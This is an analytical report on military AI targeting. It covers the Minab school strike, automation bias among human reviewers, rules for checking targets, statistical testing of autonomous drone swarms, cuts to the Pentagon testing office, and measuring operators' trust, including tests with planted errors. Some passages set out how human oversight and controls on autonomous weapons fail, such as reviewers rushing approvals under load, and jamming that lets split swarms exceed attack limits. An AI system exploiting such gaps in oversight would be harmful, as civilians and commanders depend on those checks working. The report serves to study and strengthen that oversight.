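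These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. A person could have put the compound on the list years ago, Maven could have presented it again as a priority, and a reviewer with old pictures could have dismissed an alert and approved the target. The main unresolved question is whether Maven contributed to the error or only passed it on faster. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may not have had a real chance to notice the school.

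The Pentagon's report could answer this, but it remains unpublished. Lawmakers said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted a first version in April, and that Central Command then held on to it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The elections were on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

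### Could the same tools make strikes more accurate?

Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike. Software can compare old and new satellite images of every site on a list, and it can search public records that an analyst has no time to read, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. The right search is easier to name in hindsight, once everyone knows there was a school. But checking thousands of old entries for changes is tedious work that people do badly, and a false alarm would require only a second look.

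The published accuracy figures are less favourable. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. Image recognition has improved since then, so these numbers probably understate what Maven can do today. They also measure the software working alone, and a person and a program together can outperform either if they make different mistakes and the person still examines the images.

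Software could also give officers more time to check targets. Suppose an officer spends three hours assembling the file on a target and 20 minutes checking it. If software cuts the assembly to 20 minutes, the officer can process five times as many targets with the same 20-minute check, or process the same number and spend three hours checking each.

So far, commanders seem to have chosen more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified in September, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. According to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage and told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead."

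### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Kahn and colleagues recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and procedures. Four procedures address the causes of empty approval most directly, but the evidence for them comes mostly from past failures and related experiments, not from trials of the procedures.

Checking targets using a second source addresses the lack of independent information. In July 2026, three members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Both the Patriot shootdowns and Minab support the principle, since a working link to another radar could have exposed the mistake in the first case and a recent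 photograph could have done so in the second.

However, a source can be free of AI and still not be independent. If Albergotti's account is right, people compiled the outdated entry for Minab, so a commander could have satisfied the bill by consulting the list that contained the error. A better rule would require evidence that was collected within a set period and not used in the nomination. It would also replace the kind of alert CNN's sources described with a block, so that nobody could approve a target on expired intelligence without a named senior officer's permission. This would catch errors earlier. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that by the time software asks a person to approve a particular strike, it is already too late for human control.

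A minimum review time prevents the fastest approvals, but it guarantees only that the reviewer waits. The drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues observed suggests that some people would spend the extra seconds doing nothing. A minimum also lengthens the queue. If it raised the average review from 20 to 25 seconds, the person reviewing nominations from 40 drones would be busy 83 percent of the time, and the average wait would triple to about two minutes. The minimum is more useful if the clock starts only after the reviewer has opened the latest image of the target and its surroundings. Missile defence would have to be exempt.

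Requiring reviewers to state a reason makes them do more than wait. The West Point cadets made fewer errors and were more likely to consult the tool's confidence indicators, which fits the idea that people do better when they look for grounds to accept or reject an answer. But the study did not test written reasons, and a busy officer can paste the same sentence into every file. It is harder to fake an answer to a specific question, such as "What is in the nearest building, and when was the picture taken?" The force should require an answer for approvals as well as refusals, because otherwise refusing remains more work than approving.

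A cap on the rate of nominations eases both the shortage of time and the pressure to keep pace, because a commander can no longer get more strikes by hurrying the reviewers. The evidence for a cap is again indirect, coming from the experiments behind the 70 percent ceiling on workload and from the "expediency" that officials reportedly gave as their reason for ignoring the alerts before Minab. Some real targets will escape under a cap. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would suit a far faster and larger war with a rival such as China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

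A cap per reviewer need not limit the whole campaign, though. A headquarters that wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day could review each one for 30 minutes if it had 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With only ten reviewers, the cap would limit it to 160 strikes a day. Without the cap, the headquarters could still strike all 1,000 targets with ten reviewers, but each review would last less than five minutes.

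## Testing whether the autonomy deserves trust

Reviewers are more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when those mistakes are rare, so a force also needs evidence about the machine itself. A machine's trustworthiness is how reliably it does its job in particular conditions. An operator's trust can differ from this, since operators may rely on a bad machine or doubt a good one, so their confidence is weak evidence that a drone can tell a tank from a tractor.

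Suppose the maker of the 40 tank-hunting drones reports 200 test attacks, none on a wrong target. Whether that should reassure a commander depends on where the tests took place, what else was on the range, and how many attacks the force plans to make.

A Department of Defense directive requires "rigorous" testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. The department can waive senior review for urgent military need, but the testing rules still apply. However, the directive requires only "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will avoid unintended attacks, with no numerical standard. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Unarmed machines need the same kinds of test, although the directive does not cover them.

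### From simulation to the front line

Testing normally starts in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of missions without fuel or danger. Engineers can put an ambulance beside every tank, cut the radio link at the worst moment, and repeat a failure until they understand it. If the drones attack a simulated ambulance, the engineers have found a real fault or a flaw in the simulator. But a simulation includes only the variety its designers gave it, so drones that complete a million simulated missions without error may still fail when they encounter mud, smoke or a kind of lorry that nobody modelled.

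Hardware trials run the software on the real drone, with its own camera, battery and small computer. They can show whether the drone recognises targets while vibrating in the wind, and how long it takes to obey a stop command. These trials matter because recognition software that fits on a small device can perform much worse than the laboratory version. A trial on a quiet range shows little about how the drone will perform when somebody is trying to fool it.

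The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", so a force also needs live trials against people who are free to change their methods. On the first day, the opposing team might put out plywood tanks. If the drones ignore them because they are cold, the team might put stoves inside. Such trials expose weaknesses well, but each takes so long to prepare that a force may get only a few dozen, too few to estimate how often a rare error occurs. The opposing team also has to guess what a real enemy would try. Finding a fault helps only if somebody fixes it. The Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises before the shootdowns of 2003.

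A force can then give the drones to one unit, in a limited area, with a person approving every target. This produces evidence quickly. If each drone nominates a target every 20 minutes, 40 drones make 3,000 nominations in 25 hours of flying, and investigators can check them without the drones having fired at a wrong target. But someone has to find out what each object was, and the drones may nominate the same tank 50 times. Under the directive, putting even a small batch of weapons into operational use counts as fielding, so a weapon that needs senior approval needs it before this stage.

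Monitoring continues after the whole force has the drones. It shows how they perform against real enemies and in real weather, but it is slow to reveal a change in the rate of a rare error. Suppose a force makes 500 attacks a day and the rate of wrongful attacks doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Over ten days, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from five to ten. If the force investigated whenever it counted ten or more in that time, it would have only about a 54 percent chance of noticing the change. That figure holds only if the force discovers every wrongful attack, which is hard because the drone responsible has usually blown itself up.

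### How many clean trials are enough?

The rule of three gives a quick answer for rare failures. If a machine has no failures in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each attack goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives:

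(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The manufacturer's 200 attacks without a failure support a failure rate below about 1.5 percent, because a machine with a higher rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing that record. The table shows the failure rates that longer clean records would support, and how many failures would still be possible if a force made 500 attacks a day.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Wrongful attacks at that rate, with 500 attacks a day |
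|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 15 a day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every two days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 20 days |

An error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 180 wrongful attacks a year at 500 attacks a day. The same rate would have produced 13 in the first 38 days of the Iran war. To have no more than one wrongful attack a month at 500 attacks a day, a force would need an error rate below one in 15,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 45,000 trials without an error.

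If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Even good machines will often fail once. Drones that err on average once in 3,000 attacks, a third of the allowed rate, have only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Their developers will be tempted to discount a failure caused by, say, a dirty sensor, but it should count if sensors also get dirty in war.

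The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers fly 100 attacks at each of 30 sites, and whether the drones succeed depends almost entirely on the site. The 3,000 results then provide little more information than 30 trials would, which at best is enough to show that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Testers therefore learn more by varying the weather, the season and the vehicles than by repeating the same attack.

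What the testers count also matters. Having a drone attack a tank 3,000 times on an empty range doesn't test whether it would also attack a bus. To show that it mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, testers have to present it with about 3,000 civilian vehicles. If the drones then pass 500 such vehicles on each mission, even that standard allows an average of one false target every two missions. An error rate of "one in 1,000" can therefore mean very different levels of danger to people on the road, depending on whether it is measured per vehicle or per mission.

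### Forty drones, one mistake

The average number of errors does not show whether they will happen separately or all at once. Suppose each of 40 drones has a one in 1,000 chance per mission of mistaking a tractor for a tank and attacking it. If the drones make their mistakes independently, the force would expect one wrongful attack every 25 missions. But if they all run the same software, and it fails only when a low sun makes tractors look like tanks, the force could have 999 good missions and then one in which every drone attacks a tractor. Both cases average 40 wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions, but in the second the force has no early mistake to learn from, and the operator has 40 drones to stop at once.

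Identical programs tend to fail together because they were trained on the same images and process their input in the same way. This weakens the safeguard of having drones check one another. Suppose each of three drones misidentifies 1 percent of vehicles, and the group attacks only if at least two agree. The group will be wrong about once in 3,400 vehicles if the drones' errors are independent, but once in 100 if they always err together.

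A real group will usually fall between those extremes, since one drone may see the side of a tractor while another sees its front. A force can reduce the number of shared mistakes by putting heat sensors on some drones and a second supplier's software on others. This costs more and complicates repairs, and two programs trained on similar pictures may still make the same mistakes.

The rule of three depends on the battlefield resembling the tests, and an enemy can deliberately make it differ. An enemy who discovers that a certain paint pattern hides a tank will paint every tank that way, and a failure that occurred once in 3,000 trials could then occur in almost every attack. No number of random trials can rule this out, so the force needs an opposing team to search for such weaknesses and report them to the engineers.

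### Failures that appear only in a group

Some faults do not show up when testers fly one drone at a time. Suppose each drone moves to help a neighbour that reports a tank. That is sensible for two drones, but with 40, one convincing decoy could draw most of them away from the road they were supposed to watch. Similarly, in GURU's simulations, a change that raised the success rate also raised the share of scenarios with collisions.

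The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour of the whole system that its designers did not foresee from its parts. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 40 form 780, before counting larger combinations, so a successful trial with ten is limited evidence of how 40 will behave. Testers need to fly the full group, and to remove drones and cut communication links while it is working.

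Losing a link can change what an order allows. A commander might allow a group of drones two attacks before a person has to look at the results. If jamming splits the group in half and each half keeps its own count, the drones could make four attacks without breaking the rule as programmed. Giving each drone its own fixed allowance would prevent this, but some drones would then return with attacks unused while others met tanks they were not allowed to attack.

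Errors can also spread from one machine to the next. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a bus, and a drone gets an image nine times as likely to come from a tank as from a bus. The chance that the vehicle is a tank is now 90 percent. Three independent images of that quality would raise it to 99.9 percent. But if two other drones repeat the first one's report, the chance is still 90 percent, even though the operator's screen may show three drones in agreement. The software should label each report with the sighting it came from, so that it counts each sighting only once.

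An enemy who captured a drone or broke into the radio network could send false reports of this kind. The directive requires repeated cyber testing of weapons. For a swarm, these tests should include a drone that sends false but plausible reports, because blocking outside messages does not protect the swarm from one of its own drones.

### When an update or a new theatre makes old tests less useful

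Strictly speaking, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version of the software that was tested. If engineers retrain it to recognise a new Russian lorry, it may get worse at recognising ambulances, because retraining can change how it classifies every vehicle. Repeating the trials would take 150 days at 20 live attacks a day, and Matlack and Gill expect enemies to find countermeasures to a new system within six months. That would leave the force about a month to use the system before it had to start again.

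After a weapon's initial operational tests, the directive requires engineers to test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation where they can. They must also identify new "operating states" (settings or conditions of the system). Each new state gets its own tests, as the director of the test office requires, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may call for new operational tests of the whole system.

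That works well if an update adds, for example, a mode in which the drone attacks without approval. It works less well for retrained recognition software, because the drone may choose different vehicles to attack while still searching, tracking, attacking and returning as before, with no new operating state. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the directive lets officials decide how much testing is appropriate.

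Testers can run the old and updated software on the same recorded flights and examine every vehicle that the two versions classify differently. They should withhold some recordings from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass. The force can then load the update on a few drones first, so that a new fault does not reach all 40 at once. These steps don't replace live trials, but they let testers concentrate the trials on what has changed.

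Moving unchanged software to a new place can have as large an effect. Suppose the drones make one error in 2,000 identifications in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If a tenth of the tests took place in fog, the overall error rate would be about one in 690. In a theatre with fog half the time, it would be about one in 190, or 3.6 times as high. A commander therefore needs separate results for each condition, since a single average could hide a high error rate in the conditions the drones will face.

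The directive requires monitoring and new reviews, but these help only if someone can tell from field records when conditions have changed.

### Records of failures and near misses

According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's June draft of the 2027 defence bill would create an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write criteria for verification, validation and testing into law, alongside the clauses on supervision and on recording how a weapon selected its targets.

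Near misses are the most useful incidents to record, because they usually outnumber disasters. If an operator refuses to let a drone attack an ambulance, no casualty report will mention it, but the software has made the same mistake as if the operator had approved the attack. If there were ten such refusals for every wrongful attack, a force could detect a worsening fault far sooner by counting both than by counting attacks alone.

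To interpret those counts, investigators would need the software version, place, weather and total number of nominations. Without these details, a rise from five incidents to ten could mean the drones had become worse or the force had flown twice as many of them. Units would also have to report honestly, which they are less likely to do if every report leads to punishment. A repository open to all the services would help most, since a fault the Navy finds in a recognition program may also be in the Army's drones.

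MeriTalk reported that the House version of the bill included a similar proposal for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House Armed Services Committee describes the House's separate "test and evaluation repository", despite its similar name, as a central list of test facilities that the services could use.

The final law may differ from both chambers' early drafts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House released its version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 defence act already contains a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

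### The office that checks the tests

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Congress created the director's office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office is independent of the services that buy weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. But the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

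That proposal follows a large cut in staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Civilian positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The land warfare group, which would presumably handle many ground robots, had gone from 19 positions to five.

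The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian position after the reorganisation, compared with 2.1 before it. This comparison is rough because some of those civilians do other work and the office also has military staff.

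The office's losses matter particularly for autonomy. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, and that staff told GAO they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August, members of both armed services committees complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

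Weapons that leave the oversight list must still undergo tests under Directive 3000.09, but the service that wants a weapon may then be the only one judging whether its tests were good enough. This is a particular concern for the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and new equipment. Only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the list in February 2026, and staff warned GAO that services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires.

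Congress has resisted some of this. ArcaMax reports that negotiators on the 2026 spending bill proposed $336 million for Pentagon testing, about $18 million more than the White House requested, and recorded their concern about the staff cuts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Neither measure guarantees the office enough people who understand swarms.

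### The argument for fielding weapons sooner

Hegseth argues that slow testing can also lead to deaths. If troops wait a year for a better defence against drones, some may die from attacks it would have stopped. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The 2025 memo called parts of the test office's work redundant and said they slowed the delivery of the best systems, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The memo also projected savings of $300 million a year.

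The case for cutting the Pentagon's weapons testing has some merit. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and its warning that faulty weapons could reach troops describes a risk, not a confirmed case. Enemies also change their methods so quickly that a perfect test of last year's drone may have little value. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that the Pentagon would lose independent oversight.

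Critics reply that a bad weapon also delays a good one. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that money wasted on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings and that troops will go into combat with equipment nobody has properly checked. Testing also need not wait until the end. In an earlier review, GAO recommended involving testers early, when engineers can still fix faults cheaply, but found that the Pentagon's policies for its main acquisition routes largely omitted this. By August 2026, the department had addressed none of the review's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Congress.

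The case for fielding an autonomous weapon quickly is much stronger for a gun that defends a base, which soldiers may need immediately, than for drones that hunt tanks around villages. A commander can often use piloted drones until the autonomous ones are ready. A force could therefore field the gun after fairly short trials while requiring a person to approve every attack by the autonomous drones.

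Officials choosing between acting and waiting need to see the risks of both. In a November memo, Hegseth told officials to record as a "risk of inaction" any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That is reasonable, but without a matching incident repository, a commander could see every week lost to testing and miss the failures that another week would have found.

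## Building and measuring operators' trust over time

The drones in the previous section's example were 20 times as likely to misidentify a vehicle in fog as in clear weather. An operator who checks their nominations equally closely in both conditions will either waste time on clear days or miss mistakes in fog. Testing can measure both error rates, but they help only if the operator knows them and acts on them.

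*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It also needs enough resolution to reflect differences in performance. If a drone performs much worse in fog than in clear weather, an operator who lowers their rating only from eight out of ten to seven has noticed the difference but badly underestimated it. Trust should also be specific. An operator might reasonably trust the drone to find its way home but not to tell an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier.

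### Relying too much and too little

The Patriot crews who fired on two friendly aircraft in 2003 relied too much on their machine.

Relying too little on automation is harder to find in accident reports, because a machine that nobody uses rarely causes an accident. If CNN's sources are right, the officials who ignored the software's alerts before the Minab strike made this error. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites another possible example from a study by Macdonald and Schneider, in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. That preference is a mistake only if a drone would have done the job as well. If the drone would have arrived ten minutes sooner, waiting for a crewed aircraft would endanger the soldiers on the ground.

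### How trust forms, falls and recovers

According to Lee and See, operators' early trust in a machine comes from its reputation, gossip and experience of similar equipment. They then learn from its performance, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on performance alone is fragile. If an operator knows only that a drone has found nine tanks out of ten, poor results in a town may destroy that trust. An operator who also knows that its designers trained it on open fields can stop using it in towns and keep using it elsewhere.

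In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Neville Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with a pump that sometimes failed. Their trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. This can look like an overreaction, but even a perfectly logical operator would recover slowly. A simple statistical rule estimates a machine's accuracy from its record:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

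After 48 correct nominations and no errors, the estimate is 98 percent. One error reduces it to 96 percent, and the machine then needs 49 more correct nominations to return to 98. An early error lowers the estimate more. If the machine is right three times and then wrong, the estimate falls from 80 percent to 67. A unit that introduces a drone on an easy range and hides the drone's faults may therefore win operators' trust quickly, but the first error in combat will surprise people who have never practised dealing with one.

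The rule treats all nominations alike, but an operator shouldn't. An error in fog is mainly evidence about how the drone performs in fog, and a software update makes its whole record less relevant. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes a lot as a machine gets better or worse, while others' hardly changes. A unit's average could look well calibrated even if half its operators trusted the drone too much and half too little.

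*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) followed people as they used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The more accurate they believed the AI was, the more likely they were to let it decide. The effect was weakest for images, where people already delegated often. Their general knowledge of AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. This suggests that a unit should teach operators about AI in general and also show them how the particular drone they will use has performed in each kind of weather. The West Point cadets' results concern how well people judged the advice rather than how often they took it, so the two findings don't conflict.

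Operators can learn from a system's record only if somebody tells them what happened. An officer who approves a strike may hear weeks later that the target was wrong, or may never hear. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examined a version of this problem in a series of games. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and received suggestions from two AIs, one for defence and one for offence. They did not assign blame accurately when feedback came late. In a real unit, a drone might attack the wrong lorry because its navigation put it on the wrong road, and the operator might stop trusting its image recognition rather than its navigation. Investigators should therefore tell operators which part failed as well as whether the strike was a mistake.

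### What each measure of trust misses

The Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of measuring trust. The following year, Carnegie Mellon University reported that no established standards existed for this. The centre also works on the trustworthiness of the systems themselves. In *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues (2025) advise developers on preparing the data behind a system.

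Researchers often measure trust with the Jian scale, a questionnaire from 2000 that asks people how far they agree with 12 statements about a system. One statement is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. Agreement suggests distrust for most machines, but a soldier rating a weapon could agree because they expect it to work.

In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who work at an army weapons laboratory, set out to write better questions for the centre. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a wargame, a virtual-reality trial and live firing. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. They found four underlying factors in the answers. One was how well the machine followed the plan and another was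 how dangerous it seemed, but a third made little sense because it counted positive statements about trust as negative. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and blamed some confusing questions.

The training and trials may prove more useful than the questionnaire. Eleven members of one platoon answered questions before and after training on an armed drone, and again after two sets of mock battles. In a live-fire trial, three groups used drones with different rates of success, until all three drones broke. Mezzacappa and colleagues also put body cameras on operators to see how they behaved. Their paper describes these methods but gives no results on how trust changed, because the analysis was still under way.

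Operators' behaviour and bodies provide other measures, each with its own gaps.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What operators believe about the machine, including worries that they have not acted on | What they do when they are busy |
| Acceptance and override rates | How often operators follow the machine | Whether they were right, and whether they looked |
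| Checking | Which images and other sources they opened | Whether they understood them |
| Response time | A change in habits, such as approvals that get faster as the queue grows | The reason for it |
| Physiological signals | Strain, and where the operator's eyes were pointing | Whether distrust caused the strain |

An operator's heart may race because they doubt the drone or because their building is being shelled. Eye tracking is more specific, but an operator can look at a vehicle without recognising it.

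### Why people rely on machines they distrust

Trust is only one influence on what an operator does. Lee and See name others, including workload, situation awareness and self-confidence. Suppose one officer thinks the software identifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly, and another thinks it identifies 80 percent. If the first expects to get 95 percent right without the software and the second only 60 percent, the first has less reason to rely on it, despite trusting it more.

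Time pressure has a similar effect. An officer who distrusts the software but has 54 drones in the queue may approve its nominations anyway. The records will show high reliance, which a commander could mistake for trust.

People who generally trust machines can be better at catching their failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 percent of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19 percent. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research. Until then, a force should not choose its reviewers by asking applicants how much they trust machines.

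Stated intentions are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are, but they can still differ from what people do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people used an AI to answer questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether they would delegate the task. When a person's trust rose by one unit, the odds of a stronger intention to delegate rose about 15-fold. The relationship is very strong, but people gave both responses moments apart and risked nothing by delegating. The researchers present the study mainly as a reason to measure what people actually delegate.

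In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in nine imaginary AI systems used in a large war. The systems differed in purpose, precision, regulation and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when a person kept some control. International regulation also raised trust. Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute that these results contradict the assumption that service members will trust AI automatically.

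These officers matter because the military will draw its generals and admirals from them. But the survey told them how precise each system was, whereas a real commander has to judge that from tests and experience. It also came before the 2026 war with Iran, which may have changed opinions. Lushenko (2023) had earlier warned, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers can approve AI weapons they do not trust. A force therefore cannot treat an officer's approval as proof of trust, or assume that sceptical officers will keep a doubtful weapon out of use.

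### In the Moment and decisions with no right answer

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether medics are more willing to delegate triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, to software whose priorities match their own. It observes their choice as well as asking for a rating. DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a person and two kinds of software without revealing which was which.

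In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They first measured each person's priorities, such as whether that person would put their own safety first or stop treating a patient to search for others. Participants then saw decisions from software set to match their priorities, software set to differ from them and an unadjusted baseline.

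Participants trusted the software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Still, when participants had to delegate to either the matched software or the baseline, they chose the matched software 85 percent of the time. A slight preference can settle a forced choice, and the result does not show that medics would delegate at all if they could keep the decision.

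The British defence laboratory Dstl ran related trials in October 2025. Its March 2026 article *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says that medics reviewed decisions by another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This method separates the medics' reaction to the decisions from their feelings about machines, but it cannot show whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Dstl did not publish results with the article.

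In the Moment's measure of trust is hard to interpret because it deliberately uses cases where experts disagree, so agreement with the medic takes the place of a correct answer. Among other priorities, it studied how far medics favour patients from their own unit. The Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first. Software that copied a medic's bias towards their own unit could therefore gain that medic's trust by making an unlawful choice.

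The second phase of the programme began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, this phase aims at decisions that no person reviews and at raising the preference for matched software over the baseline from 60 to 85 percent. A force would need evidence beyond these preferences that the patients did better.

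### Testing operators with planted errors

Many other decisions, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, do have a right answer, at least in part. A unit can plant known errors of this kind among the machine's nominations to find out whether its operators catch the machine's mistakes.

Suppose trainers take 600 nominations from recorded flights, 540 sound and 60 wrong. The wrong ones might include tractors, decoys, tanks beside ambulances and targets with outdated images. An operator reviews them at the pace and workload planned for the mission, without knowing which are wrong. At 20 seconds each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the trainers would spread it over several sessions.

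If the operator rejects all 60 wrong nominations, trainers can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. At the same confidence level, the rate could be as high as 7.7 percent after one miss and about 12 percent after three. The trainers must also count refusals of sound nominations, since an operator who refused everything would catch all 60 errors. Refusing 27 of the 540 sound nominations, for example, would lose 5 percent of real targets.

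A perfect score on a test with planted errors can hide weaknesses. If the test contains 15 errors of each of four kinds, catching all of them shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 18 percent. Operators may also learn to recognise a planted file by some irrelevant detail, such as an odd serial number. People stay alert in a test where one nomination in ten is wrong, but they may miss a far larger share of errors in service, where perhaps one in 1,000 is wrong.

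Making planted errors rarer is more realistic, but the test takes longer. If one in every 100 nominations contains a planted error, an officer who reviews 50 nominations a day would need 120 working days to see 60 errors. Ten officers together would need only 12 days, but this would measure the team's miss rate rather than each officer's. Each officer would see only about six planted errors, and one who caught all six could still have a miss rate as high as 39 percent.

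The test can help a commander estimate how many mistakes will get past both the machine and the person. If one nomination in 100 is wrong and the operator misses 5 percent of the wrong ones, about one nomination in 2,000 will lead to a wrongful approval. This estimate holds only if the machine's real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. A plywood tank that fools the software may fool the operator too, so trainers should take the planted errors from records of near misses wherever they can.

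### Should a unit plant errors in live operations?

Similarly, airport security software adds images of guns to X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the guns were fake. Planting test items in live operations would show how operators behave there, which no exercise can fully reproduce.

The obvious danger of planting test targets for armed drones is that an operator approves one and a drone attacks it. A hidden tag could stop the drone's weapon from firing, but it would not stop an artillery unit from firing on coordinates the operator passed by radio. Planted nominations would also delay real ones. A less obvious danger is that operators start to guess which targets are tests. They might refuse a real tank that is about to fire on friendly troops, or approve a doubtful target because they assume the system will block a bad one.

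A unit should not put false targets in a queue connected to weapons. It can get most of the benefit by replaying recent missions on a separate system, at unannounced times during a normal shift, while someone else covers the live queue. It could also plant errors in live work, such as a suggestion to point a camera at an empty field, if the task is reversible and someone is ready to correct the result.

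### Extending a machine's authority in stages

The evidence on testing, workload and trust suggests increasing a machine's authority gradually. The plan in the table is a synthesis of that evidence, not the policy of any armed force.

| The machine's authority | Evidence needed before granting it | Events that should withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only, while a person carries out the action separately | Simulation and hardware trials; operators have practised spotting its known faults | So many errors that checking them takes longer than working without the machine |
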